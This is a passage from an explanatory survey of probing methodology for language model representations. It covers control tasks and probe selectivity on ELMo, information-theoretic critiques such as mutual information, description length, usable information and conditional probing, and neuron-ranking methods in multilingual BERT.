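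This control task is probably easier than the one for tags. The probe must memorise one of three behaviours for each word type instead of one of 45 tags, and the ends of a sentence are presumably easy to find. The real task is harder than tagging, because the head may be anywhere in the sentence. Selectivity is therefore likely to be lower for dependency edges whatever the network encodes, so comparing selectivity between the two tasks makes little sense.

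### Two probes with nearly the same accuracy

The main experiments used ELMo's layer 1. The linear probe scores each tag with a weighted sum of the activations. The alternative is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that computes hidden units from the activations and then tag scores from the hidden units. MLP-1 has one hidden layer and MLP-2 has two, with 1,000 units per layer by default. An ELMo representation has 1,024 neurons, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and MLP-1 has about 1.07 million.

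The linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on the control task, so its probe selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. MLP-1 scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its probe selectivity was 4.5 points. A researcher who looked only at accuracy on real tags would call the two probes equivalent, or slightly prefer the MLP. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the extra 0.1 points may come from the MLP's greater flexibility and may not add to what we know about ELMo.

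These figures don't show how much of a probe's accuracy on real tags comes from the network and how much from memorisation. The linear probe's 71.2% measures only how well it can memorise arbitrary labels. A probe that could memorise nearly everything may still have relied on grammatical information in the representation, especially if that was easier to learn. High control accuracy means only that the score on real tags can't rule out memorisation. This applies even to the linear probe, since 71.2% is far more than guessing among 45 labels would give.

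### Restricting the probe

Hewitt and Liang then looked for ways to make probes memorise less without losing accuracy on the real task.

| Restriction | Values tried | Effect on tag probes | Effect on dependency probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller hidden layer, or a matching limit on the linear and bilinear probes | 2 to 45 units for tags, 5 to 100 for edges | raised probe selectivity at little cost, for example with 10 units | same, with 50 units |
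| Fewer training sentences | 4,000 or 400 instead of 39,832 | raised probe selectivity | real accuracy fell considerably |
| Weight decay, an L2 penalty on the probe's weights | 0.01 to 10 | raised probe selectivity at some values | particularly effective at some values |
| Dropout on the inputs and any hidden units | probability 0.2 to 0.8 | no consistent gain for MLPs | large gain for the bilinear probe, mixed results for MLPs |
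| Early stopping | 1,500 to 50,000 training steps instead of 100,000 | little effect | raised probe selectivity of MLPs |

Small hidden layers may succeed because a layer of 10 units can pass on only 10 numbers per word. Those may be enough for grammatical properties that thousands of words share, but to learn random labels, the probe must tell those words apart. Voita and Titov's results fit this explanation. They used a training method that removes unnecessary units from the probe. On ELMo's layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real tags, but 272 and 260 for the control. It also kept 664 of ELMo's 1,024 neurons as inputs for the real tags and 824 for the control.

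Dropout was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time. Researchers usually use it to reduce overfitting, when a classifier does much better on its training data than on new data. But a probe that memorises word types doesn't look overfitted, because most words in the new text also appear in the training data. Narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy therefore need not reduce such memorisation.

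The next table gives the accuracy on the real task and on the control task, and the difference between them. The last three rows show settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for high accuracy and high probe selectivity. Their simplest probe was linear for tags and bilinear for edges. The bilinear probe computes the score of a pair of words as a weighted sum of products of their activations.

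| Setting | Probe | Tags: real / control | Probe selectivity | Edges: real / control | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Linear or bilinear | 97.2 / 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 / 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Default | MLP-1 | 97.3 / 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 / 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Default | MLP-2 | 97.3 / 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 / 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Dropout 0.4 | Linear or bilinear | 97.1 / 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 / 73.7 | 16.7 |
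| Dropout 0.4 | MLP-1 | 97.5 / 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 / 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Dropout 0.4 | MLP-2 | 97.4 / 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 / 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Hand-picked | Linear or bilinear | 97.0 / 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 / 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Hand-picked | MLP-1 | 97.2 / 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 / 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Hand-picked | MLP-2 | 97.2 / 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 / 89.8 | 3.0 |

A few differences are off by 0.1, presumably through rounding. The paper is also inconsistent about two settings. The text gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the default bilinear probe, but the table lists it as the selectivity with dropout. The table's caption gives a limit of 10 for all the hand-picked tag probes, but the text gives 45 for the MLPs.

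For tags, the hand-picked MLP-1 is a clear improvement, because its control accuracy falls by 12 points and its real accuracy by only 0.1. For dependency edges, however, the same probe loses 1.8 points of real accuracy. The verdict against dropout holds for the MLPs but not for the bilinear probe. With dropout, the bilinear probe had more than twice the probe selectivity of the hand-picked version and was only 0.6 points less accurate.

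Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes were the most selective, even after tuning, but they don't recommend them for everything. The most accurate dependency probes were MLPs, which suggests that a bilinear function can't extract all of ELMo's information about syntax. A researcher who insists on the simplest probe may miss a concept that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

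Hewitt and Liang also trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes to predict part-of-speech tags and compared the errors by hand. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", where the annotators marked "rental" as an adjective. The linear probes were better at recognising singular proper nouns. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLPs often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the corpus treats it as singular. Hewitt and Liang hypothesise that the MLP detects signs of plurality and of a proper noun separately and then combines them. If so, the category "plural proper noun" is partly constructed by the probe, and a search for neurons that encode it would instead find neurons for plurality and neurons for proper nouns.

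Linear probes have remained more selective in newer models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied control tasks to 25 language models, up to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict each word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. For both properties, linear probes were on average more selective than probes with a hidden layer of 64 units, although the hidden-layer probes were often slightly more accurate.

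### Which layer of ELMo is better at parts of speech?

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2, which seems to show that layer 1 represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with the default probes and added an untrained network, which takes ELMo's trained layer 0 as input and processes it with random weights. The table's control accuracies for the untrained network and layer 2 were calculated by subtraction.

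| Representation | Linear: real / control | Probe selectivity | MLP-1: real / control | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 / 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 / 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 / 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 / 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 / 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 / 88.2 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, accuracy is 0.6 points higher on layer 1 than on layer 2, but probe selectivity is 5.4 points lower because control-task accuracy is 6.0 points higher. Layer 1 is closer to the input, and word identity is easier to read from it. Knowing the word helps a great deal in predicting its tag, so the probe might be more accurate on layer 1 only because the word is easier to recognise there.

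The higher probe selectivity of layer 2 does not establish that it represents parts of speech better, because a layer can gain selectivity just by losing information about word identity. Hewitt's post claims only that the result reopens the question. The MLP's 0.3-point difference in accuracy between the layers is also doubtful. When Voita and Titov trained an MLP-2 probe with different random seeds, layer 1 scored higher with one seed (97.48 to 97.31) and layer 2 scored higher with another (97.48 to 97.38).

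Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as more selective for all probes and both tasks, but their bilinear probe for dependency edges had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. That difference is too small to matter, since the same probe's accuracy on layer 1 is 89.0% in one of their tables and 89.7% in another. But its accuracy fell from 89.7% on layer 1 to 84.5% on layer 2, a much larger gap than for part-of-speech tags. The argument about word identity is therefore considerably stronger for parts of speech than for syntax.

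Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, tested the explanation more directly. They gave the probe layer 0, the word's context-free vector, along with the contextual layer, to measure only what the contextual layer added. Layer 1 still led layer 2 on detailed English tags, but by 0.21 to 0.20 bits of usable information, down from 0.20 to 0.16 under the usual comparison. Most of layer 1's lead had come from information already in the context-free vector.

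### Control tasks and untrained networks

High accuracy may mean little, since MLP-1 scored 97.1% on the untrained network, slightly more than on ELMo's trained layer 2. Zhang and Bowman (2018) had already reported a similar result in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained recurrent networks on four tasks, including translation and language modelling, and compared them with networks that kept their random initial weights. Their probe was an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table gives its accuracy on Penn Treebank tags, using the best layer of the best trained network and layer 1 of an untrained one. The lookup column gives the accuracy of assigning each word its most frequent tag.

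| Labelled data for the probe | Lookup | Untrained network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

When the probe gets all the data, training the network seems to add only about three points. With 1% of the data, the difference is 20 points, and the untrained network does worse than the lookup. CCG supertags, the more detailed syntactic labels, show the same pattern. Cutting the probe's data to 1% lowers accuracy from 93.1% to 83.9% for the best trained network and from about 85% to about 61% for the untrained one.

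Zhang and Bowman's explanation was that the probe memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. An untrained recurrent network can support this because it still mixes each word with its neighbours, though at random. To test the idea, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the network's state, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one, so the trained networks' better results on tags can't come from making words easier to identify.

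An untrained baseline estimates what the network's training added by changing the representation while keeping the real labels. As Hewitt notes in his post, it does not directly measure what the probe can do on its own. A control task is meant to measure this, by keeping the representation and changing the labels. Hewitt and Liang use both methods when they compare ELMo with the untrained network. Layer 2's accuracy is within 0.3 points of the untrained network's, but its probe selectivity with the linear probe is 10.8 points higher. They infer that a probe on layer 2 relies less on word identity and must be using something about parts of speech that ELMo learned.

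The inference is reasonable but indirect, because real tags may require much less information about word identity than random labels do. Zhang and Bowman's experiment with 1% of the data supports the same conclusion more directly, since it compares trained and untrained networks on the real task. It also supports Hewitt and Liang's finding that reducing the training data makes tag probes more selective, because a probe trained on only a few hundred sentences can't memorise many words.

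### Limits of the control

The control task measures one shortcut, memorising labels by word type, but other probing tasks allow different shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from different positions in a model's step-by-step reasoning, where position alone helps to predict the label. Its control therefore assigns a random label to each position instead of each word type. A further control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main experiments outperformed this control.

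If the training and test data have no word types in common, memorising words can't help a probe. For this reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses no control task when it probes for how many times a letter occurs in a word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) does use controls, even though its data don't overlap, for tasks about short sequences of words. The control probes did worse than always guessing the average, so their scores were negative, and subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

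Probe selectivity also depends on how closely the concept follows the word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports negative probe selectivity throughout training for the distance between a word and its head and for the word's depth in the syntactic tree. Both depend mainly on context, while word identity is easy to read from the representation, so the random labels were easier to learn than the real ones. Li and Subramani found a probe selectivity of 40 to 60 points for inflection but close to zero for lexemes, which they take as a sign of surface correlations. Selectivity for lexemes is also low because a lexeme, like a control label, is largely a label on a word type. Probe selectivity near or below zero is therefore poor evidence that a concept is missing from the representation.

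Hewitt and Liang never altered ELMo's activations, so high probe selectivity in their experiment can't show whether ELMo uses the information that the probes read. It also can't show which neurons hold the information, because each probe received the entire vector. Durrani and colleagues found higher probe selectivity for small sets of neurons, but this is partly to be expected, since a probe with fewer inputs has less capacity to memorise words.

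The earlier example, in which h1 and h2 both track plural nouns but only h1 affects the output, illustrates the first problem. A probe on either neuron is perfect on the real task. On a control task with two equally likely labels, it can do little better than guess, because the neuron has the same value for every plural noun. Both neurons therefore get a probe selectivity of about 50 points, although ablating h2 does not change the output.

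## Replies to the control-task critique

Hewitt and Liang treated a probe's ability to memorise as a problem to control. In 2020, one group of researchers replied that a probe cannot be too powerful, and another that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, begin by asking what probing is supposed to estimate. Their answer is mutual information. Let T be a word's part-of-speech tag and R its representation. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before one sees the representation, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

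I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, because that would require the true probability of every tag. But any probe's loss gives an upper limit on it. The loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct tag. It equals H(T | R) plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is never negative, so the loss is never less than the remaining uncertainty.

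In the English data of Pimentel and colleagues, H(T) was about 3.61 bits, and their best probe on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. The representation therefore has at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would have given a lower bound of only 3.11, so the most accurate probe available, however large, is the right one for estimating how much information there is. On this view, Hewitt and Liang present a false choice between "the representation encodes the concept" and "the probe learned the task", because a probe can extract only information that the representation contains.

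Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has one label everywhere, so the task doesn't resemble natural language. They add that maximising selectivity produces a probe that is bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. This last objection is weaker than it looks, because one can agree that speakers memorise words and still ask, as Hewitt and Liang did, whether the memorising happened when the language model was trained or when the probe was.

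### Why a representation can't add information

The argument has a surprising consequence, which follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. For any function c,

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

Processing data can lose information about a variable but can't add any. Suppose "love" is a noun in half of the sentences it appears in and a verb in the other half, and the rest of the sentence always determines which. The sentence then has one bit of information about the word's part-of-speech tag. A network computes its representation from the sentence alone, so the representation has at most one bit, and less if the network gives the same vector to a noun use and a verb use.

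Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two words in context receive exactly the same vector. The assumption is mild, since there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. It means that each vector identifies its sentence, so one could in principle recover the sentence from the vector. The inequality, applied to this reverse step, shows that the sentence can't have more information than the vector, so the two amounts must be equal.

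So BERT's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about any syntactic property as the sentence itself does. Nothing in the proof depends on training, so the same is true of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. The reasoning also applies to a single neuron. If its activation differs, even by a tiny amount, for every word in every sentence, it has as much information about plural number as the whole layer, so mutual information can't be used to rank such neurons. Pimentel and colleagues accept the result for representations and call the search for syntax in them "nonsensical" under their definition.

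Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem but fault the definition. They imagine a representation that gives each sentence its own integer. It has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation but is obviously less useful, so they conclude that probing should not try to estimate mutual information. This seems the better conclusion, because a definition under which BERT scores no higher than a list of integers doesn't capture what researchers wanted to know.

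Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract. They urge others to define ease of extraction, a task they consider harder than counting a probe's layers. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) also treats measuring ease of decoding as the purpose of probing, and adds that larger probes need more training data.

### Control functions

As a replacement for control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which keep the real labels and degrade the representation. Theirs replace a word's contextual representation with a vector that depends only on the word type. One version uses fastText, a published set of context-free word vectors, and another uses a code that merely identifies the word. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

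G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

They estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs of different sizes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The table shows five of the languages, with all figures in bits. The last column is for dependency labels, such as subject or object, which depend more on context.

| Language | H(T), tags | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Gain, tags | Gain, dependency labels |
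|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

For part-of-speech tags, the gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, it was positive in all eleven but never exceeded about 12% of the initial uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues infer that parts of speech are a poor test of contextual representations, because the word alone is usually enough to predict its tag. This fits earlier studies, in which guessing each word's most frequent tag was a strong baseline.

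The negative gains are a bigger problem. By the data-processing inequality, a gain can't be negative, since the fastText vector is a function of the word and the word is recoverable from BERT's representation. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the probes having too little data to learn to recover the word. But then their figures depend on how easily a probe can extract the information, which the theory leaves out. Perfect probes would remove the negative values, but the gain would then equal the information about the linguistic property that the sentence adds to the word, which depends on the language and not on BERT.

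### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Voita and Titov proposed a way to measure how easily labels can be extracted from representations. They imagine that Alice has the representations and the labels, while Bob has only the representations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The smallest number of bits she can use is the description length, which is small when the labels follow from the representations in a simple way.

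Their online code works as follows:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any model. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels sent so far. They use the same starting weights and training procedure, so they get identical probes and Alice doesn't have to send the weights.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
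4. They train a new probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat until Bob has everything.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

where tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, θᵢ stands for the weights of the probe trained on those labels, and the sum runs from the first block to the last but one.

Suppose the first block has 100 labels from a set of 45 tags. Sending it takes 100 · log₂ 45, or about 549 bits. The next 100 labels take 100 bits if the probe trained on the first block gives each correct tag a probability of 0.5, and about 432 bits if it gives each a probability of 0.05. A concept that a probe can learn from a few examples therefore gets a shorter code than random labels do, because the probe cannot predict the random label of a word type it has not seen. In the experiments, the first block was 0.1%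 of the 950,028 training labels, and each later block roughly doubled the total number sent.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice does send the probe's weights. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send, so this code favors simple probes. The two codes correspond to two of Hewitt and Liang's restrictions, less training data and smaller hidden layers, but the researcher doesn't have to choose how severe the restriction is.

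They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's setup, with ELMo, the Penn Treebank and the default MLP-2 probe. Each cell gives the real part-of-speech task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

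On layer 1, accuracy on the real task and the control task differs by less than six points, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. On layer 0, accuracy is higher on the control task, but the code is still much shorter for the real one. The probe can learn the random labels, but only after seeing a great many examples.

The result hardly depended on the choice of probe. Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe settings, combining one or two hidden layers with five layer sizes from 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight settings and on the real task in two, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten. The online code for real tags took 163 to 173 kilobits on layer 0, 87 to 96 on layer 1 and 107 to 116 on layer 2, so the order of the layers was the same for every probe.

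Description length is stable across probes on the real task, but on the control task the layer 1 codes ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits. Subtracting the real task's description length from the control's, to get a counterpart of probe selectivity, would therefore make the result depend on the probe again. The online and variational codes also don't always rank networks the same way. For coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) on layer 2, the online code was shorter for trained ELMo than for a randomly initialised version, at 55 kilobits to 65, but the variational code was slightly longer, at 56.8 to 54.3.

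A more serious difficulty is that description length doesn't remove the influence of word identity. Real tags and control labels both take fewer bits on layer 1 than on layer 2, so the lower figure for real tags may reflect word identity rather than a better representation of the tags. Hewitt and Liang's doubt about comparing these layers by accuracy therefore applies equally to bits.

### Do control tasks and control functions agree?

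Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang in the terms that their critics had chosen. They rearranged the formula for a probe's loss:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

A low loss can come from a representation with a lot of information or from a probe with a small KL penalty, and they identify the second case with a probe that "learns the task". The loss alone can't distinguish the two cases. If H(T) is 3.6 bits, a representation with 3.5 bits of information and a penalty of 0.3 gives the same loss, 0.4, as one with 3.3 bits and a penalty of 0.1.

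This is a good reason not to compare representations by loss alone, but a weaker defence of the dichotomy. A small penalty means that the probe has extracted nearly all the information in the representation, and extracting it can't push the loss below what the representation allows. Pimentel and colleagues could accept the formula and still recommend the best probe.

Zhu and Rudzicz then asked whether the two kinds of control lead to the same choice of probe. When both are measured by loss, each estimates the mutual information with an error of the same form, the KL penalty on the real task minus the KL penalty on the control. The derivation assumes that the control labels are statistically independent of the representation. That isn't true of Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which the label depends on the word and probes predicted it with over 90% accuracy. The conclusion may still hold.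 If all the representations being compared identify the word, they have the same amount of information about the control labels, so the extra term introduced by this dependence is constant.

The experiments are less convincing. Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked the probes by selectivity and by gain. They report that the two criteria "highly agree", but the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call these figures comparable to a strong baseline, the correlation between an accuracy version and a loss version of the same control. But that correlation was no higher than 0.18, so matching it is very weak evidence that the criteria agree.

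The criteria did agree on some rules of thumb. A little weight decay helped, stopping before 24,000 training steps could hurt, and a probe with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units beat the simplest probes. Belinkov cites the work as showing that the criteria are almost equivalent "both theoretically and empirically", but this overstates the empirical agreement.

### Information that a limited probe can use

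The most direct answer to the problem of the serial numbers is to include the reader's limits in the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain why with the example of encrypted messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. According to standard information theory, an intercepted message has as much information about the enemy's plans before decryption as after it, but the encrypted version is useless to anyone who has limited computing power and no key.

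Their definition starts from a set V of permitted prediction functions, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any function in V can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without seeing X. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. When V is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information.

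Suppose that neurons a and b are each 0 or 1 at random, and a word is plural exactly when they differ. Together they determine the word's number, so their mutual information with it is one bit. A linear probe on a and b can do no better than guess, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer has a neuron that is active exactly when a and b differ, a linear probe on that neuron can recover the whole bit. The mutual information is still one bit, but the network has made the word's number linearly readable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) draws the same distinction between information that is present in a highly nonlinear form and information that a linear predictor can use.

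Usable information also has a practical advantage over mutual information, which is hard to estimate between high-dimensional vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information from a finite sample, with a known margin of error, if the predictor family V is simple enough.

An obvious objection is that the answer now depends on V, which the researcher picks. Hewitt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the choice of V is a hypothesis about the form in which the network encodes a concept. They advise choosing V for reasons outside the theory. This is reasonable if researchers state the hypothesis, since the method can test whether a linear probe can read number from a layer, but not whether the layer encodes number.

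### Giving the probe the baseline

Usable information doesn't by itself separate grammar from word identity either, since a linear probe can read both. To correct for this, researchers usually subtracted the score of a probe on context-free vectors from the score of a probe on the representation. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this difference can badly mislead. A representation might encode a word's tag only where the word itself doesn't determine the tag. Such cases are rare, so the representation would score worse than the context-free vectors, although it contains exactly the information they lack.

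In conditional probing, one probe receives a baseline B joined to the representation, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in their performance is what the representation adds to B. Anything the second probe can memorise about words cancels out. In practice, Pimentel and colleagues compute their gain by the older subtraction, in which one probe gets only the representation and the other only the baseline. This is how BERT could score below fastText in Basque and Turkish. A probe with both vectors could have relied on fastText alone.

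For ELMo, conditioning on the context-free layer removed most of layer 1's lead over layer 2 on detailed part-of-speech tags. It halved the lead on a coarser set of 17 tags, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, but reduced it only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits on dependency labels. This supports the suspicion that word identity explains less of the difference between layers for syntax than for tags. In RoBERTa, the apparent fading of part-of-speech information in later layers was limited to information already available in the context-free layer. Information added by context remained readable much deeper in the network. Conditioning did not change the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

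Conditional probing is limited by its dependence on V. If a linear probe can't read some fact about a word from layer 0 but can read it from layer 1, the fact counts as new in layer 1, even though it concerns only the word itself and layer 1 has just made it easier to read.

### Controls in current use

In his survey of this debate, Belinkov doubts that probing can support absolute claims about the quality of a representation, but he thinks it can support relative ones, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. He recommends control tasks for studying properties of words. For properties of sentences, he recommends control datasets, in which the property is useless for the model's own task. He advises researchers interested in ease of extraction to also measure the probe's complexity, and those who propose a new probe to report the trade-off between accuracy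 and complexity. Researchers who want to know whether the model uses a property, he says, have to intervene in the model. Where possible, he prefers methods that don't train a probe.

Work on large language models in 2025 and 2026 still uses control tasks, but their form varies. Li and Subramani used random labels for word types, much as Hewitt and Liang did, while others randomise by position or shuffle the labels. These papers are too few to show what is customary, but they suggest that researchers now choose a control to suit the shortcut they are worried about.

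*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* extends the original design furthest. For statistics about two or three successive words, its control assigns a random value to each pair or triple instead of each word. The paper also applies the control to gradients. It measures how much of the loss gradient lies in the directions a concept probe uses, compared with random directions, throughout the training of two Pythia models. It then subtracts the same measurement for a control probe, since the gradient might favour the concept probe's directions only because they help identify words. The corrected measure first peaked before the steepest rise in probe selectivity for 11 of 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger.

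### The question behind each measure

Part of the dispute is about which question probing should answer. The strongest probe is the right choice for measuring how much information the network's representations contain, but a restricted one is better for finding which information is easy to read from them.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mutual information, estimated with the best probe | How much could an ideal reader learn about the concept from the representation? |
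| Gain over a control function | How much more could that reader learn from the representation than from the word alone? |
| Probe selectivity | How much better does this probe do on the concept than on arbitrary labels for the same words? |
| Description length | How few examples, or how simple a probe, are enough to learn the concept? |
| Usable information | How much can a probe of a stated kind read out? |
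| Conditional probing | How much can such a probe read out beyond what a baseline already gives it? |

Usable information, probe selectivity and conditional probing can give very different results for the same neuron. Suppose a neuron is active on the names of months and silent on everything else, and that months make up 1% of the words in a text. A threshold on the neuron's activation identifies every month, so the neuron has all the usable information about the concept. Its probe selectivity is only about one percentage point, because a control probe that always guesses the more common label is right 99% of the time. Conditional probing gives it a score of roughly zero if the context-free word vectors also identify months.

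## Neuron rankings tested in multilingual BERT

Hewitt and Liang used their control task to test probes. In 2020, Durrani and colleagues adapted it to test a set of selected neurons. For both the real task and the control task, they trained linear probes first on all the neurons in a model and then on only the top neurons in their ranking.

| Model and task | Neurons selected | Real accuracy, all / selected | Probe selectivity, all / selected |
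|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, parts of speech | 400 of 9,984 | 96.04% / 95.86% | 14.45 / 31.68 |
| XLNet, parts of speech | 400 of 9,984 | 96.13% / 96.49% | 23.49 / 31.82 |
| BERT, semantic tags | 400 of 9,984 | 92.09% / 92.12% | 5.77 / 27.17 |
| BERT, CCG supertags | 1,500 of 9,984 | 92.16% / 92.36% | 7.33 / 15.06 |

In part-of-speech tagging with BERT, using only the 400 selected neurons lowered the probe's control-task accuracy from about 82% to 64%, while accuracy on the real tags hardly changed. Durrani and colleagues conclude that the smaller probe memorises less and that their selection works. The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow, because any 400 neurons would cut the probe's weights from about 449,000 to 18,000. Testing the ranking would require comparing the selected neurons with 400 random ones, but they compared them only with the full set.

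They also considered choosing neurons by probe selectivity instead of accuracy. This is hard because removing a neuron can lower accuracy on both tasks and leave the difference between the two accuracies unchanged.

### Judging a ranking by its own probe

Researchers usually take a ranking from a probe and then evaluate it with the same probe. They give the probe only the top 10 or 50 neurons and treat its accuracy as a measure of how good the ranking is. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this accuracy also depends on the probe, since a strong probe can score well even on badly chosen neurons. To separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe, they tested each ranking with two different probes.

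Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking neurons, which they call Linear, Gaussian and Probeless. Linear adapts a method from Dalvi and colleagues that ranks neurons by the weights of a linear probe. Antverg and Belinkov's version averages each neuron's absolute weights over all labels, because the original procedure gave every label an equal number of places in the ranking, even if one label had ten important neurons and another had two.

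### The Gaussian probe

The Gaussian ranking comes from *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020). They wanted to score a group of neurons by how well a probe can predict the concept from that group. They expected this to be more robust than using a probe's weights, which depend on correlations between neurons, on their variance and on the penalty. But an ordinary probe must be retrained for every group. Even if one adds neurons one at a time, choosing 50 out of 768 requires training about 38,000 probes for a single grammatical property.

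Their solution was a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of a property, such as past or present tense, they fit a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the representations of the words with that value. The Gaussian has a vector of means μᵥ and a matrix Σᵥ, which contains the neurons' variances and the covariances between them. The probability of value v for a word with representation h is then

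p(v | h) = p(v) · N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ) / Σᵤ p(u) · N(h; μᵤ, Σᵤ)

where N is the height of the Gaussian at h, p(v) is how common the value is, and the sum in the denominator runs over all values u of the property. Suppose a neuron averages 3 in past-tense verbs and 1 in present-tense verbs, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the tenses are equally common. For a verb with an activation of 2.5, the heights are in the ratio 0.88 to 0.32, so the probability of past tense is about 73%.

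To get a probe for a smaller group of neurons, one simply deletes the other neurons' entries from μᵥ and Σᵥ. This makes a greedy search affordable:

1. Fit the Gaussians once, on all 768 neurons.
2. Score each neuron by itself, using the log-probability that the probe gives to the correct values in held-out text, and keep the best neuron.
3. Score each remaining neuron together with those already kept, and add the best one.
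4. Repeat step 3 until the group has 50 neurons.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this method to 36 languages, using the output vector of multilingual BERT's final layer. On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons captured most of the information that the probe could find about a property, and two neurons were enough to largely separate English past from present tense. In fastText's context-free vectors, only about 10 neurons were needed. They compared the models using estimates of mutual information because accuracy could mislead. In Latin, for example, the probe's average accuracy was slightly over 65%, but always guessing the most common value was about as accurate.

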